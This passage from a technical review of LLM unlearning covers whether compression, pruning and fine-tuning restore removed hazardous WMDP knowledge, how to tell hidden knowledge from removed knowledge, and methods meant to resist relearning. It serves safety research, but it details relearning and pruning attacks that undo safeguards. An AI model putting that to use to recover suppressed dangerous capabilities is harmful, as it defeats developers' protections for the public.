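A developer who wants a small model without hazardous knowledge can unlearn that knowledge before or after compressing the model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried both orders and found that unlearning first usually worked better. The model scored 45% on WMDP when they quantized it to four bits with GPTQ and then unlearned with RMU, compared with 27% when they applied RMU first.

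Their procedure may explain this. Most compressed models have to be expanded before further training, so the researchers expanded the model, applied the unlearning method, and compressed it again. After the first round of quantization, every weight equals one of the allowed values, which is in the middle of the interval that rounds to it. If the second round uses the same values, any weight that unlearning moved by less than half a step rounds back to where it started, and the update is lost.

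This may not apply to AWQ, which rescales the weights before rounding and could use different scales the second time. With AWQ at four bits, the order made almost no difference, as the model scored 27% when quantization came first and 29% when RMU came first.

Pruning first also made unlearning less effective. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues set 45% of the weights to zero with a method called Wanda and then applied RMU, the WMDP score was 39%, compared with 29% in the reverse order. The gap was larger for gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss. With a quarter of the weights pruned using SparseGPT, the score was 50% when pruning came before unlearning and 27% when it came after.

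Gradient difference with four-bit GPTQ was an exception. The WMDP score was near chance in either order, but the MMLU score was 56% when quantization came first and 32% when unlearning came first. Four-bit rounding probably didn't cause the lower score, because the model scored only 35% at eight bits. Gradient difference seems to have been unstable in these experiments, so they don't reliably show which order is best for that method.

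### Routine pruning after unlearning

Łucki and colleagues showed that deleting carefully chosen weights can undo much of RMU's effect. Ordinary pruning to save memory doesn't target those weights, but it can still restore knowledge. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B scored 26% on WMDP after unlearning with gradient difference. Removing a quarter of the weights with Wanda raised the score to 35%, and removing 45% raised it to 46%. The original model scored 50% after the same 45% pruning, so pruning the unlearned model had restored most of the hazardous knowledge that could survive pruning at that level.

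SparseGPT did not have this effect. With 45% of the weights removed, the same unlearned model scored only 28%. Wanda deletes the least important weights, judged by their size and the strength of their inputs, and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, which may help preserve the effect of unlearning. Unlearning with RMU held under both pruning methods, with scores of 25–29% at every level of pruning.

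A small student project in 2026 also found partial recovery, though its results are preliminary. It used NPO to make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn facts about invented authors. Four-bit quantization closed about 22% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, measured by the probability each assigned to the correct answers. Deleting the smallest 20% of the weights closed 42%. With two other unlearning methods, no form of compression closed more than 3% of the gap without ruining the model.

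Even the 42% did not amount to usable knowledge. The student read 20 answers by hand, and neither the pruned model nor the four-bit model stated the forgotten facts in any of them. The student tested each setting only once, so the peak at 20% could partly be noise.

### Making unlearning survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, a remedy that uses a higher learning rate so that more weights cross a boundary. Raising the rate for the whole network damages it badly, so SURE first measures how strongly each module, such as an attention head or the feed-forward part of a layer, affects the forgetting loss. It then updates only the top 1–10% of modules, at ten times the previous learning rate.

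The table shows how SURE changed the scores of four-bit models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. In each cell, the first number is the score without SURE and the second is the score with it.

| Method | Continuing passages | Questions about the novels | Questions about the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + output matching | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
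| NPO + retain training | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + output matching | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

SURE stopped most of the recitation but was less reliable at suppressing knowledge. With NPO and output matching, the score on questions about the novels rose to 36.9, about the same as the 36.8 scored by the quantized original. All four models also lost some of the knowledge they were meant to keep. The first one seems to have forgotten the novels thoroughly, but even at full precision its score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to zero on general trivia. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the settings.

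*QUAIL* (2026) describes a less direct way to push weights across rounding boundaries. It requires unlearning to change the model's output scores, the numbers the model converts into probabilities for the next token, by at least a set margin. A larger margin should force larger changes in the weights, but also reduce general performance more. The paper reports better resistance to quantization on MUSE and on a collection of misinformation from Twitter. However, the method doesn't guarantee that any particular weight will cross a boundary, because the margin applies only to the outputs.

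Khan and Sohel include rounding in the training itself. Their method minimizes

−E_forget(θ) − α · E_forget(Q(θ)) + λ · E_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, Q(θ) for the same weights after four-bit rounding, and E for the prediction error on each set. The second term rewards the model for forgetting after rounding as well as before it. Training can't use this term directly, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged and so gives no indication of which way to move. The method therefore calculates the error with the rounded weights but adjusts the weights as if no rounding had taken place.

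The resulting model answered only about 4% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly, both at full precision and at four bits, in all three training runs. But its accuracy on the retain set was also about 4.5%, compared with 52.1% after ordinary gradient ascent, so it doesn't demonstrate selective forgetting. With α set to 1, the model scored 31.7% on the retain set but still answered 27.5% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly at full precision. Raising α to 1.5 or more made it forget nearly everything.

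Khan and Sohel argue that none of the methods they tested can forget well, preserve other knowledge and keep the facts forgotten after four-bit rounding, but one run of SalUn met all three of their conditions. SalUn is an older method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. It kept about 58% accuracy on the retain set, and its accuracy on the forgotten facts after rounding was 4.4%, 5.5% and 5.6% in three runs, so two runs narrowly missed the 5% limit. These goals do conflict, but the conflict may be less severe than the collapse of Khan and Sohel's own method suggests.

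Sadhu and colleagues designed their method, MANSU, to give every change a minimum size. They first estimate which feed-forward layers contribute most to the model's answers on the forget set, and train only those layers, skipping the weights that matter most for retained knowledge. After training, they compare each weight's total change, c, with a minimum, δ:

if 0 < |c| < δ, replace c with δ · sign(c)

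A weight that has moved up slightly therefore moves up by δ instead. For Llama-3.1-8B they set δ to about 0.00084, roughly 70% of the narrowest gap between NF4 values. By the formula given earlier, a weight in the narrowest interval would then cross a boundary only about 70% of the time, and weights in wider intervals would cross less often, although they describe this choice of δ as a guarantee that changes will survive quantization.

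The paper also contradicts itself about this step. In one passage, it describes the method as canceling changes smaller than δ instead of enlarging them. That version can't have produced the published results. The listed settings allow at most 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, which would move a weight by only about 0.00003, so canceling every change below δ would restore the original model.

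MANSU's unlearning survived quantization. It lowered Llama's biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and four-bit rounding lowered it further, to 39.0%. Without the minimum change, the score was 51.3% at full precision and about the same at four bits, so the enlarged changes also caused part of the forgetting. The MMLU score fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%, but this may understate the loss of general knowledge, because Sadhu and colleagues used other MMLU questions as the retain set during training.

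The forgetting was far from complete. After correction for guessing, the four-bit Llama model kept 14.0 of its original 51.3 points on the biology questions, or 27%. Qwen-3-8B kept 60%, as its raw score fell only from 80.3% to 58.1%. MANSU also lowered the Llama model's score on a separate set of biology questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, from 76.3% to 52.3%.

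## Telling leftover knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Rounding a model's weights often fails to bring back knowledge that a little fine-tuning restores, so fine-tuning is the more sensitive test. But fine-tuning can also teach the model new facts, or hints about which answers tend to be right, while rounding can't teach it anything.

Feng and colleagues showed that a model can learn such hints from text that seems unrelated to the answers. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. The questions covered only some of the authors, but the model then did significantly better on questions about authors it had never been trained on. The gain can't be leftover knowledge, because Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed. An unlearned model could exploit the same patterns in the questions, and a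 researcher might mistake its higher score for recovered knowledge.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues saw no such gain with their own text and test on the same authors. So whether fine-tuning teaches the answers depends on the text and the test, and researchers have to check each combination.

Feng and colleagues recommend giving each test an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information it can put into the model. Keeping the new text short is not enough, because a paragraph of ordinary English can hold the answers to 157 four-option questions, which amount to only 314 bits. Choosing text that reveals nothing about the answers is safer, however long the text is.

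### Testing facts that retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger built their test around this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete removal, nobody could work out from the weights which year was correct. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A reference model that never saw such a fact meets it too, so it is less demanding than requiring that no trace of a whole capability remain.

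Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in three steps:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another, and unlearn all of them.
2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
3. They test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining should undo any general tendency to withhold the facts, but it can't teach the model the answers to the test questions. If the model answers those questions well, unlearning hid the facts rather than removing them.

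Each dataset had 785 questions, with 628 for retraining and 157 for the test. The first covered the dates of 20th-century events, and its wrong answers could be very close to the right one. For example, the options for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The second used MMLU questions, divided into groups of subjects with little in common, so that the model was retrained on some groups and tested on another. The third used the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Many of these overlap or follow the same template, and strict filtering cut them from 3,260 to 785. The fourth consisted of random names paired with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

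The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss), and training on sentences that stated wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by suppressing one format.

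On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the unlearned models were, after retraining, at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. Correcting for guessing lowers this share somewhat, for example to about 81% if the retrained original scored 70%. Each measured accuracy could also be off by about 5.5 percentage points. Even allowing for both, most of the facts were still in the weights.

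The dates dataset gives the most convincing evidence that the knowledge was left over. Retraining on WMDP questions could teach a model to spot correct answers by their length, but every option in the dates dataset is a four-digit year. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the accuracy on dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

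### The corrected result for birthdays

The first version of the paper reported that retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. An ICLR reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. They replaced the duplicates with new pairs and repeated the experiments. This time, retraining could not recover most of the birthdays after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The ratio of accuracy to that of the retrained original model fell below 35% for both methods but stayed high for RMU. The results for facts from pretraining did not change.

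To check that the birthdays were independent, the researchers also retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on the test birthdays was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The original model probably knew nearly all the birthdays, because the researchers had just taught them to it. If so, a ratio below 35% means an accuracy of about 35% at most. The unlearned models were therefore within about four points of a model that had never known the birthdays, so by this test, two fairly simple methods had come close to removing that knowledge.

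Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model that later training can easily reverse. This would also explain why RMU did worse. Gradient ascent roughly reverses the training that taught the birthdays, while RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged and distorts the activations.

The randomness of the birthdays may also matter. A model has to memorize each one without support from related knowledge, and unlearning may erase such isolated facts more easily. But the exact years of historical events are also nearly independent of one another, and retraining recovered those. To separate the two explanations, researchers could mix invented birthdays into the pretraining text and test whether that makes them harder to remove.

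The corrected result agrees with *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, which found that unlearning erases planted facts faster than knowledge from pretraining. But that result comes from a single dataset, and planted facts are not always easy to remove. News articles that researchers had taught Llama 2 by fine-tuning largely came back after four-bit rounding.

### Deliberately hidden facts

The birthday result could also mean that the facts were still in the model and retraining failed to reveal them. Deeb and Roger tested this by building a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it the birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, which stored the facts in the first half. They then froze the first half, so that the birthdays had to remain there, and applied gradient difference to the second half.

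They also required the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, so it had to learn whose birthdays to withhold. After much trial and error, they got a model that correctly answered 35% of the unlearned questions and 82% of the retained ones. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, so the method detects at least one kind of selective hiding.

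The test could still miss other kinds of hidden knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training it to reveal some facts might not help it reveal the others. A model that resists fine-tuning could also pass the test while keeping the knowledge, although Deeb and Roger overcame one such defense by searching widely over training settings.

The method is also hard to apply to skills. The ability to write code can't be divided into hundreds of independent pieces, because practicing one programming task improves performance on others. For hazardous capabilities, the method can therefore test separate facts but not the skill of combining them.

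### Reading answers from inner layers

Researchers can look for the answers inside a model without retraining it. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies this final step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the token the model would favor if it stopped there. Łucki and colleagues used it on WMDP biology questions, comparing the scores for the letters A to D at every layer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the logit lens at the best layer, in normal testing, and after fine-tuning on five forget-set examples.

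| Model | Normal test | Logit lens | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 66.2 | – |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 48.2 | 57.3 |

The logit lens found the least knowledge in the RMU model, which recovered the most after fine-tuning. Finding little with the lens therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. The lens can find only answers that the model works out while reading the question, and RMU's distortion stops the later layers from working them out. Li and colleagues' classifiers, which found almost nothing in RMU models, had the same limitation.

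A high reading is more informative than a low one. The refusing model gave few correct answers in the normal test, but the lens read the correct answer from an inner layer for 48.2% of questions, so the model was computing many answers that it didn't output. (The paper's text gives 56%, which doesn't match its table.) The lens needs no training, so unlike a classifier, it can't learn the answers itself.

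Researchers can also transplant parts of the original model into the unlearned one. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) does this by patching activations and, in a separate experiment, by restoring the earlier values of selected weights. It concludes that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing that knowledge. These experiments may also reteach the knowledge they test for, since the transplanted activations or weights could contain the answers.

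### Measuring damage to a circuit

Sadhu and colleagues proposed a measure that looks at the connections a model uses to produce an answer. A *circuit* is the set of connections that contribute most to some kind of answer. To find it, they give the original model pairs of prompts, one with the right answer to a forget-set question and one with a wrong answer. They then estimate how much each connection e contributes to the difference in the model's output. This estimate is the connection's attribution score, s_e. After unlearning, they calculate the scores again and compare them:

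CAD = Σ |s_e(θ) − s_e(θ′)| / Σ |s_e(θ)|

Here θ is the original weights, θ′ is the weights after unlearning, and the sums run over the connections in the original circuit. CAD stands for *circuit attribution divergence*.

Suppose a circuit has three connections, with scores of 5, 3 and 2. If unlearning lowers them to 1, 0 and 1, the changes add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Dividing by the original total of 10 gives a CAD of 0.8. If unlearning leaves the circuit unchanged and only makes a later layer replace the answer with a refusal, CAD is 0. Sadhu and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a dismantled circuit and a value near 0 as an intact one.

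The formula doesn't fully support that interpretation, because it counts increases as well as decreases. If all three scores doubled, to 10, 6 and 4, the changes would add up to 10 and CAD would be 1, just as if all three had fallen to zero. General damage to the model can also produce a high CAD. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure how much activations change outside the circuit, and count unlearning as structural only if this change is small, with 0.30 as the limit.

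The paper's own method, MANSU, had a CAD of 1.143 on biology with Llama-3.1-8B, with a change of 0.138 outside the circuit. LUNAR, a method that steers activations by retraining a single matrix, had a CAD of 0.041. But MANSU still had a CAD of 0.511 when applied to the layers that contributed least to the answers, so a fairly high CAD does not require editing the layers that matter most.

More importantly, Sadhu and colleagues never compared CAD with relearning. Nobody has shown that CAD predicts which models regain the knowledge after fine-tuning, as a useful measure of removal should. CAD did not reliably predict recovery after four-bit rounding. On cybersecurity questions with Qwen-3-8B, two variants of NPO had CAD values of 0.630 and 0.771, but rounding raised their accuracy by 13.3 and 11.0 points. LUNAR's CAD value was only 0.027, and its accuracy rose by 1.3 points, although LUNAR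 had lowered accuracy so little that there was not much to regain. The limit on changes outside the circuit would have ruled out both NPO variants, so the two measures together did better than CAD alone.

Sadhu and colleagues did not test RMU, which would be an obvious test case because other researchers have shown that the knowledge survives in RMU models. RMU retrains weights in three layers, but Sadhu and colleagues write that it makes no edits to the weights, and they expect a CAD near 0 for that reason.

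The published CAD values also need checking. In all 40 results for methods other than MANSU and LUNAR, CAD matches a separate measure of how much activations change inside the circuit to three decimal places. Sadhu and colleagues explain that the two measures track each other when a method changes the whole network. But two different formulas would almost never agree that closely, and one of the methods edited only three layers.

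### Comparing activations before and after unlearning

A simpler approach measures how far unlearning has moved a model's activations overall. Xu and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which a layer's activations vary most in the original model. They then locate each model's average activations along those directions. The *mean PCA distance* is how far this average has moved from its position in the original model, averaged over all layers. They also use *centered kernel alignment*, which compares the pattern of similarities between a layer's activations for different inputs with the pattern in the original model. It equals 1 when the pattern is unchanged.

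These measures can help when a model's accuracy has collapsed, because accuracy alone may not show how much the model can recover. Xu and colleagues made Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds. Training on random labels cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 0.1% at one learning rate and to 0.0% at a higher one. Although the two models were almost equally inaccurate at that point, the first reached 80.8% after relearning and the second only 4.3%.

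The table shows results for gradient ascent, including the mean PCA distance on the forget set before relearning.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 133.2 | 2.1 |

Two of the models could recover and one could not, and the distance distinguished between them. But the model that could not recover had an accuracy of 1.8% on retained text even after relearning, so the distance detected general destruction rather than the selective removal a developer wants.

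Relearning also raised some models above their original accuracy, to as much as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen the features linked to the forgotten text. A simpler explanation is that the models were tested on the forget set just after training on it again. Giving the original model the same extra training would show how much of the gain was new learning.

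Models with almost the same distance can also recover by very different amounts. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain loss to only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting seemingly irreversible, although accuracy on retained text had also fallen, from 65.5% to 55.9%. The distance was 11.8, almost the same as for the gradient ascent model that recovered fully after relearning on the forget set. The relearning data may explain the difference, since they found that forget-set text restores accuracy faster than other text. They therefore say that the distance predicts recovery only when the data and the amount of relearning stay fixed.

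A large distance doesn't prove removal either. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text far from their original values, yet ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of its effect. Losing one fact may barely change a model's average activations, so a small distance doesn't prove that a particular fact has survived.

Researchers could validate these internal measures by testing them on a model whose contents they already know. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a two-layer network in which researchers can read stored knowledge directly from the weights. A measure that failed to distinguish removal from hiding in this network would be hard to trust on a large model.

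### What fine-tuning adds to other tests

Tests that change the weights usually recover more knowledge than tests that only observe the model. Łucki and colleagues report that Che, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, attacked eight methods for removing capabilities and found all of them vulnerable to varying degrees. According to Feng and colleagues, the same paper found that fine-tuning tends to recover at least as much knowledge as prompting or reading inner activations. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what someone might extract by an untried method. Xu and colleagues likewise found that quantization could not restore models whose accuracy had collapsed, even when relearning could.

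The estimate can be too low. Łucki and colleagues recovered slightly more knowledge by blocking the signal that RMU adds to the activations than by fine-tuning on five examples. Any single fine-tuning run may also use too little text or the wrong kind. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* notes that after relearning, some models systematically avoid the forgotten topic, which would make them look as if they had lost the knowledge.

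The format of the fine-tuning data also matters. Feng and colleagues applied NPO to multiple-choice questions on biology and RMU to whole documents, then fine-tuned each model on retained material in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the knowledge could pick the wrong format and underestimate what remains.

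Feng and colleagues also scored the same biology questions in two ways. When they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, fine-tuning restored accuracy to roughly its original level. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each option, recovery was much weaker, particularly after NPO. Some of the recovery in letter-based scores may therefore have come from skill at multiple-choice tests. They recommend reporting results in several formats, including written answers.

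### The tests compared

In the table, a false positive suggests leftover knowledge when there is none, and a false negative misses knowledge the model still has. A low circuit attribution divergence or a low activation distance suggests leftover knowledge.

| Test | What it can show | Causes of false positives | Causes of false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning on forget-set examples | How cheaply someone could restore the capability | The examples teach the answers or test-taking patterns | Too little training or unsuitable settings |
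| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Whether the weights still hold knowledge that the text does not contain | The text overlaps with the test or repairs general damage | The topic or format fails to reactivate the knowledge |
| Retraining on some facts and testing others | Whether independent facts survived unlearning | Some facts give clues to others | The model hides each fact separately or resists fine-tuning |
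| Four-bit rounding or pruning | Whether knowledge was present before any new training | The change repairs general damage | The suppression survives compression, as RMU's often does |
| Logit lens | Whether the model works out answers that it then withholds | Picking the best of many layers inflates the score | An early distortion stops the model from working out the answer |
| Circuit attribution divergence | Whether the connections behind an answer still contribute as before | Unlearning destroyed something the answer needs outside the circuit | General damage or stronger connections raise the value |
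| Activation distance | How far unlearning has moved the model's processing overall | Losing a few facts barely moves the average | A large but easily reversed distortion raises the value |

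## Unlearning methods designed to resist relearning

A little fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge that RMU, NPO and similar methods suppress, so researchers have tried to design unlearning methods that resist it. Several of these methods hold up well against short fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Whether they also resist longer training or a higher learning rate depends on the *relearning budget*, which is the amount of text, number of steps and learning rate that a test allows.

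### Preparing for later fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an unlearning method that simulates later fine-tuning as part of its training. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text, measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will recover less. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a model is trained to respond to further training in a particular way. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the tests its developers considered. But the simulations require a lot of computation and cover only the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers anticipate.

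*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) replaces the simulated runs with a single worst-case change to the weights. Its method minimizes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + α · L_retain(θ)

where δ is a small change to the weights θ, and ρ limits its size. If L_forget stays low for every such change, the model sits in a flat region of the loss, and a little fine-tuning should not undo the unlearning. This technique is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ordinary NPO ends at a sharp point, where small changes to the weights can reverse it, and adding SAM matched TAR's resistance at far lower cost. However, the protection reaches only as far as ρ, and longer fine-tuning can move the weights further than that. In later tests, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM reduced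 recovery in some settings but not others, often at some cost to general ability.

### Simpler optimizers

The *optimizer* is the rule that turns a loss into changes to the weights. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, found that cruder optimizers can make unlearning more robust. Standard optimizers such as Adam use the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss for each weight. Second-order optimizers such as Sophia also estimate its curvature, while zeroth-order ones only compare the loss at slightly different weights. An optimizer can also discard part of the gradient. The crudest version of Adam keeps only the sign:

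θ_new = θ − η · sign(m)

Here m is Adam's usual update direction and η is the learning rate, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down.

Lang and colleagues applied NPO with different optimizers to the two models from the MUSE benchmark, Llama 2 7B and ICLM-7B, then rounded the models to four bits. The optimizers gave similar results before rounding. After rounding, models trained with ordinary Adam regained more of the forgotten text than those trained with its sign-only version, and models trained with Sophia regained the most. The proposed explanation is that a noisy optimizer can settle only where noise has little effect on the loss, so later changes to the weights also have little effect on the finished model.

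Lang and colleagues also propose a hybrid of first-order and zeroth-order updates, because zeroth-order updates alone unlearn less precisely. They report that unlearning resists relearning better with simpler optimizers, but their standard relearning test is short, at 100 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set.

### Sparing what harmless text can repair

Sondej and Yang argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages too much. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, or because it understands the word "capital" less well. By their measure, an update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Fine-tuning on other capitals can then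 repair the shared damage and restore the answer "Paris" too.

CIR filters out the shared part of each update. The update to a feed-forward layer is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the most common directions from both. For the activations, a, it calculates

a′ = a − Σ (a · v_k) v_k

where the v_k are 24 directions that the texts have most in common, beginning with the average. It does the same with 36 directions for the gradients. What remains is mostly specific to the fact.

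Sondej and Yang unlearned WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then applied Deeb and Roger's held-out test with 100 passes of fine-tuning. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods a 3% rise. Even with the stricter limit, CIR's reduction in accuracy after relearning was 80 times the best competitor's on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the competing methods barely reduced accuracy after relearning. Biology accuracy can fall only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so an 80-fold ratio means the best competitor lowered it by about half a point at most.

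The amount of damage also predicted how much forgetting fine-tuning could reverse. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning never raised accuracy above its level when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, though it usually reversed forgetting that occurred after that point. Sondej and Yang found this threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

CIR's forget set contained three short sentences for each test question, all paraphrasing the fact to be removed. To remove a whole subject, a developer would need a list of the dangerous facts, and Sondej and Yang expect there to be orders of magnitude more of them. The method also relies on the assumption that whatever is common across texts is harmless. They note that this suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may draw on very common representations.

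Xiao, Xu and colleagues, who developed the related method MCU in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how far activations moved in each direction during unlearning and how far they moved back during relearning. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions in which activations vary most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Directions with little variation recovered less. Their theory predicts that after T relearning steps, the recovered share of the change along direction k is about

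1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction in 20 steps. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would recover only about 2% in that time and would need 2,000 steps to reach 90%. By this formula, resistance only buys time. Xiao and colleagues add that gradients along minor directions differ so much between texts that they tend to cancel out, which might prevent full recovery even in a long run. The derivation assumes that activations change linearly with the weights and that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

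The basic method, MLP breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers on hazardous text away from their original direction. MCU removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, whereas CIR filters the updates. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after unlearning and after relearning on separate facts.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
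|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

After relearning, the model treated with both CIR and MCU had 4% of its original biology knowledge and 20% of its cybersecurity knowledge, compared with 87% and 94% for MLP breaking alone. These figures are corrected for guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by less than one point in both cases. These results are among the strongest for any unlearning method on knowledge from pretraining. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and MCU helped little without it.

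The results also depend on the settings. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 24.3% when MCU removed four directions but 36.7% when it removed two. With RMU as the basic method, cybersecurity accuracy rose from 31.7% to 43.3% despite both additions.

Pruning can use a similar idea. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activation that enters it, so text that leaves this input near zero can't repair the weight. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) therefore delete about 3% of the feed-forward weights, choosing large ones whose inputs are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. This lowered Qwen2.5-14B's cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and one pass of fine-tuning on retained text left it at 41.7%. The same fine-tuning raised the score of an RMU version of the model from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning also cut the MMLU score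 from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU barely changed it. The protection should weaken when the fine-tuning text includes forgotten material, which activates the inputs again.

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues attribute superficial forgetting to "cover layers", which learn to suppress hazardous answers and so shield the knowledge in other layers from further unlearning. Their method, KUnBR, moves blocks of layers from a partly unlearned model back into the original and continues unlearning there, with the surrounding layers frozen so that they can't learn to suppress the answers instead. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP facts that the relearning text left out rose from 29.2% to 38.8% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 29.9% to 64.9% for RMU. On Zephyr-7B, KUnBR's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 42.7%, leaving the model with about half of the original's margin above chance.

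### Shaping the loss to slow relearning

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a method designed to make the hazardous loss hard to reduce. One part of the method creates a plateau in this loss around the released weights. During training, it takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest, then penalizes the reduction. For a small step, the reduction is about ρ times the length of the loss's gradient, so the penalty makes that gradient small.

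The other part increases the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. A loss with a high condition number resembles a long, narrow valley. Steps have to be small to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the squared distance to the best weights by at most 1 − 1/κ. After 100 steps, at most 0.003% of it remains if κ is 10, but as much as 90% may remain if κ is 1,000. These are upper limits, and training can go faster, so Nguyen and colleagues added the plateau.

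BECON was tested on Zephyr-7B by combining it with NPO and then fine-tuning the model on samples from the WMDP biology forget set. The results were reported as unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy on the biology test, and are converted to accuracy here. After 60 samples, accuracy was 36% with BECON and 63% with NPO alone. The original Zephyr scores about 64%, so the NPO model had recovered almost completely, while the BECON model had regained a little over a quarter of the original's above-chance score. In a separate test of three passes over the relearning data, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON.

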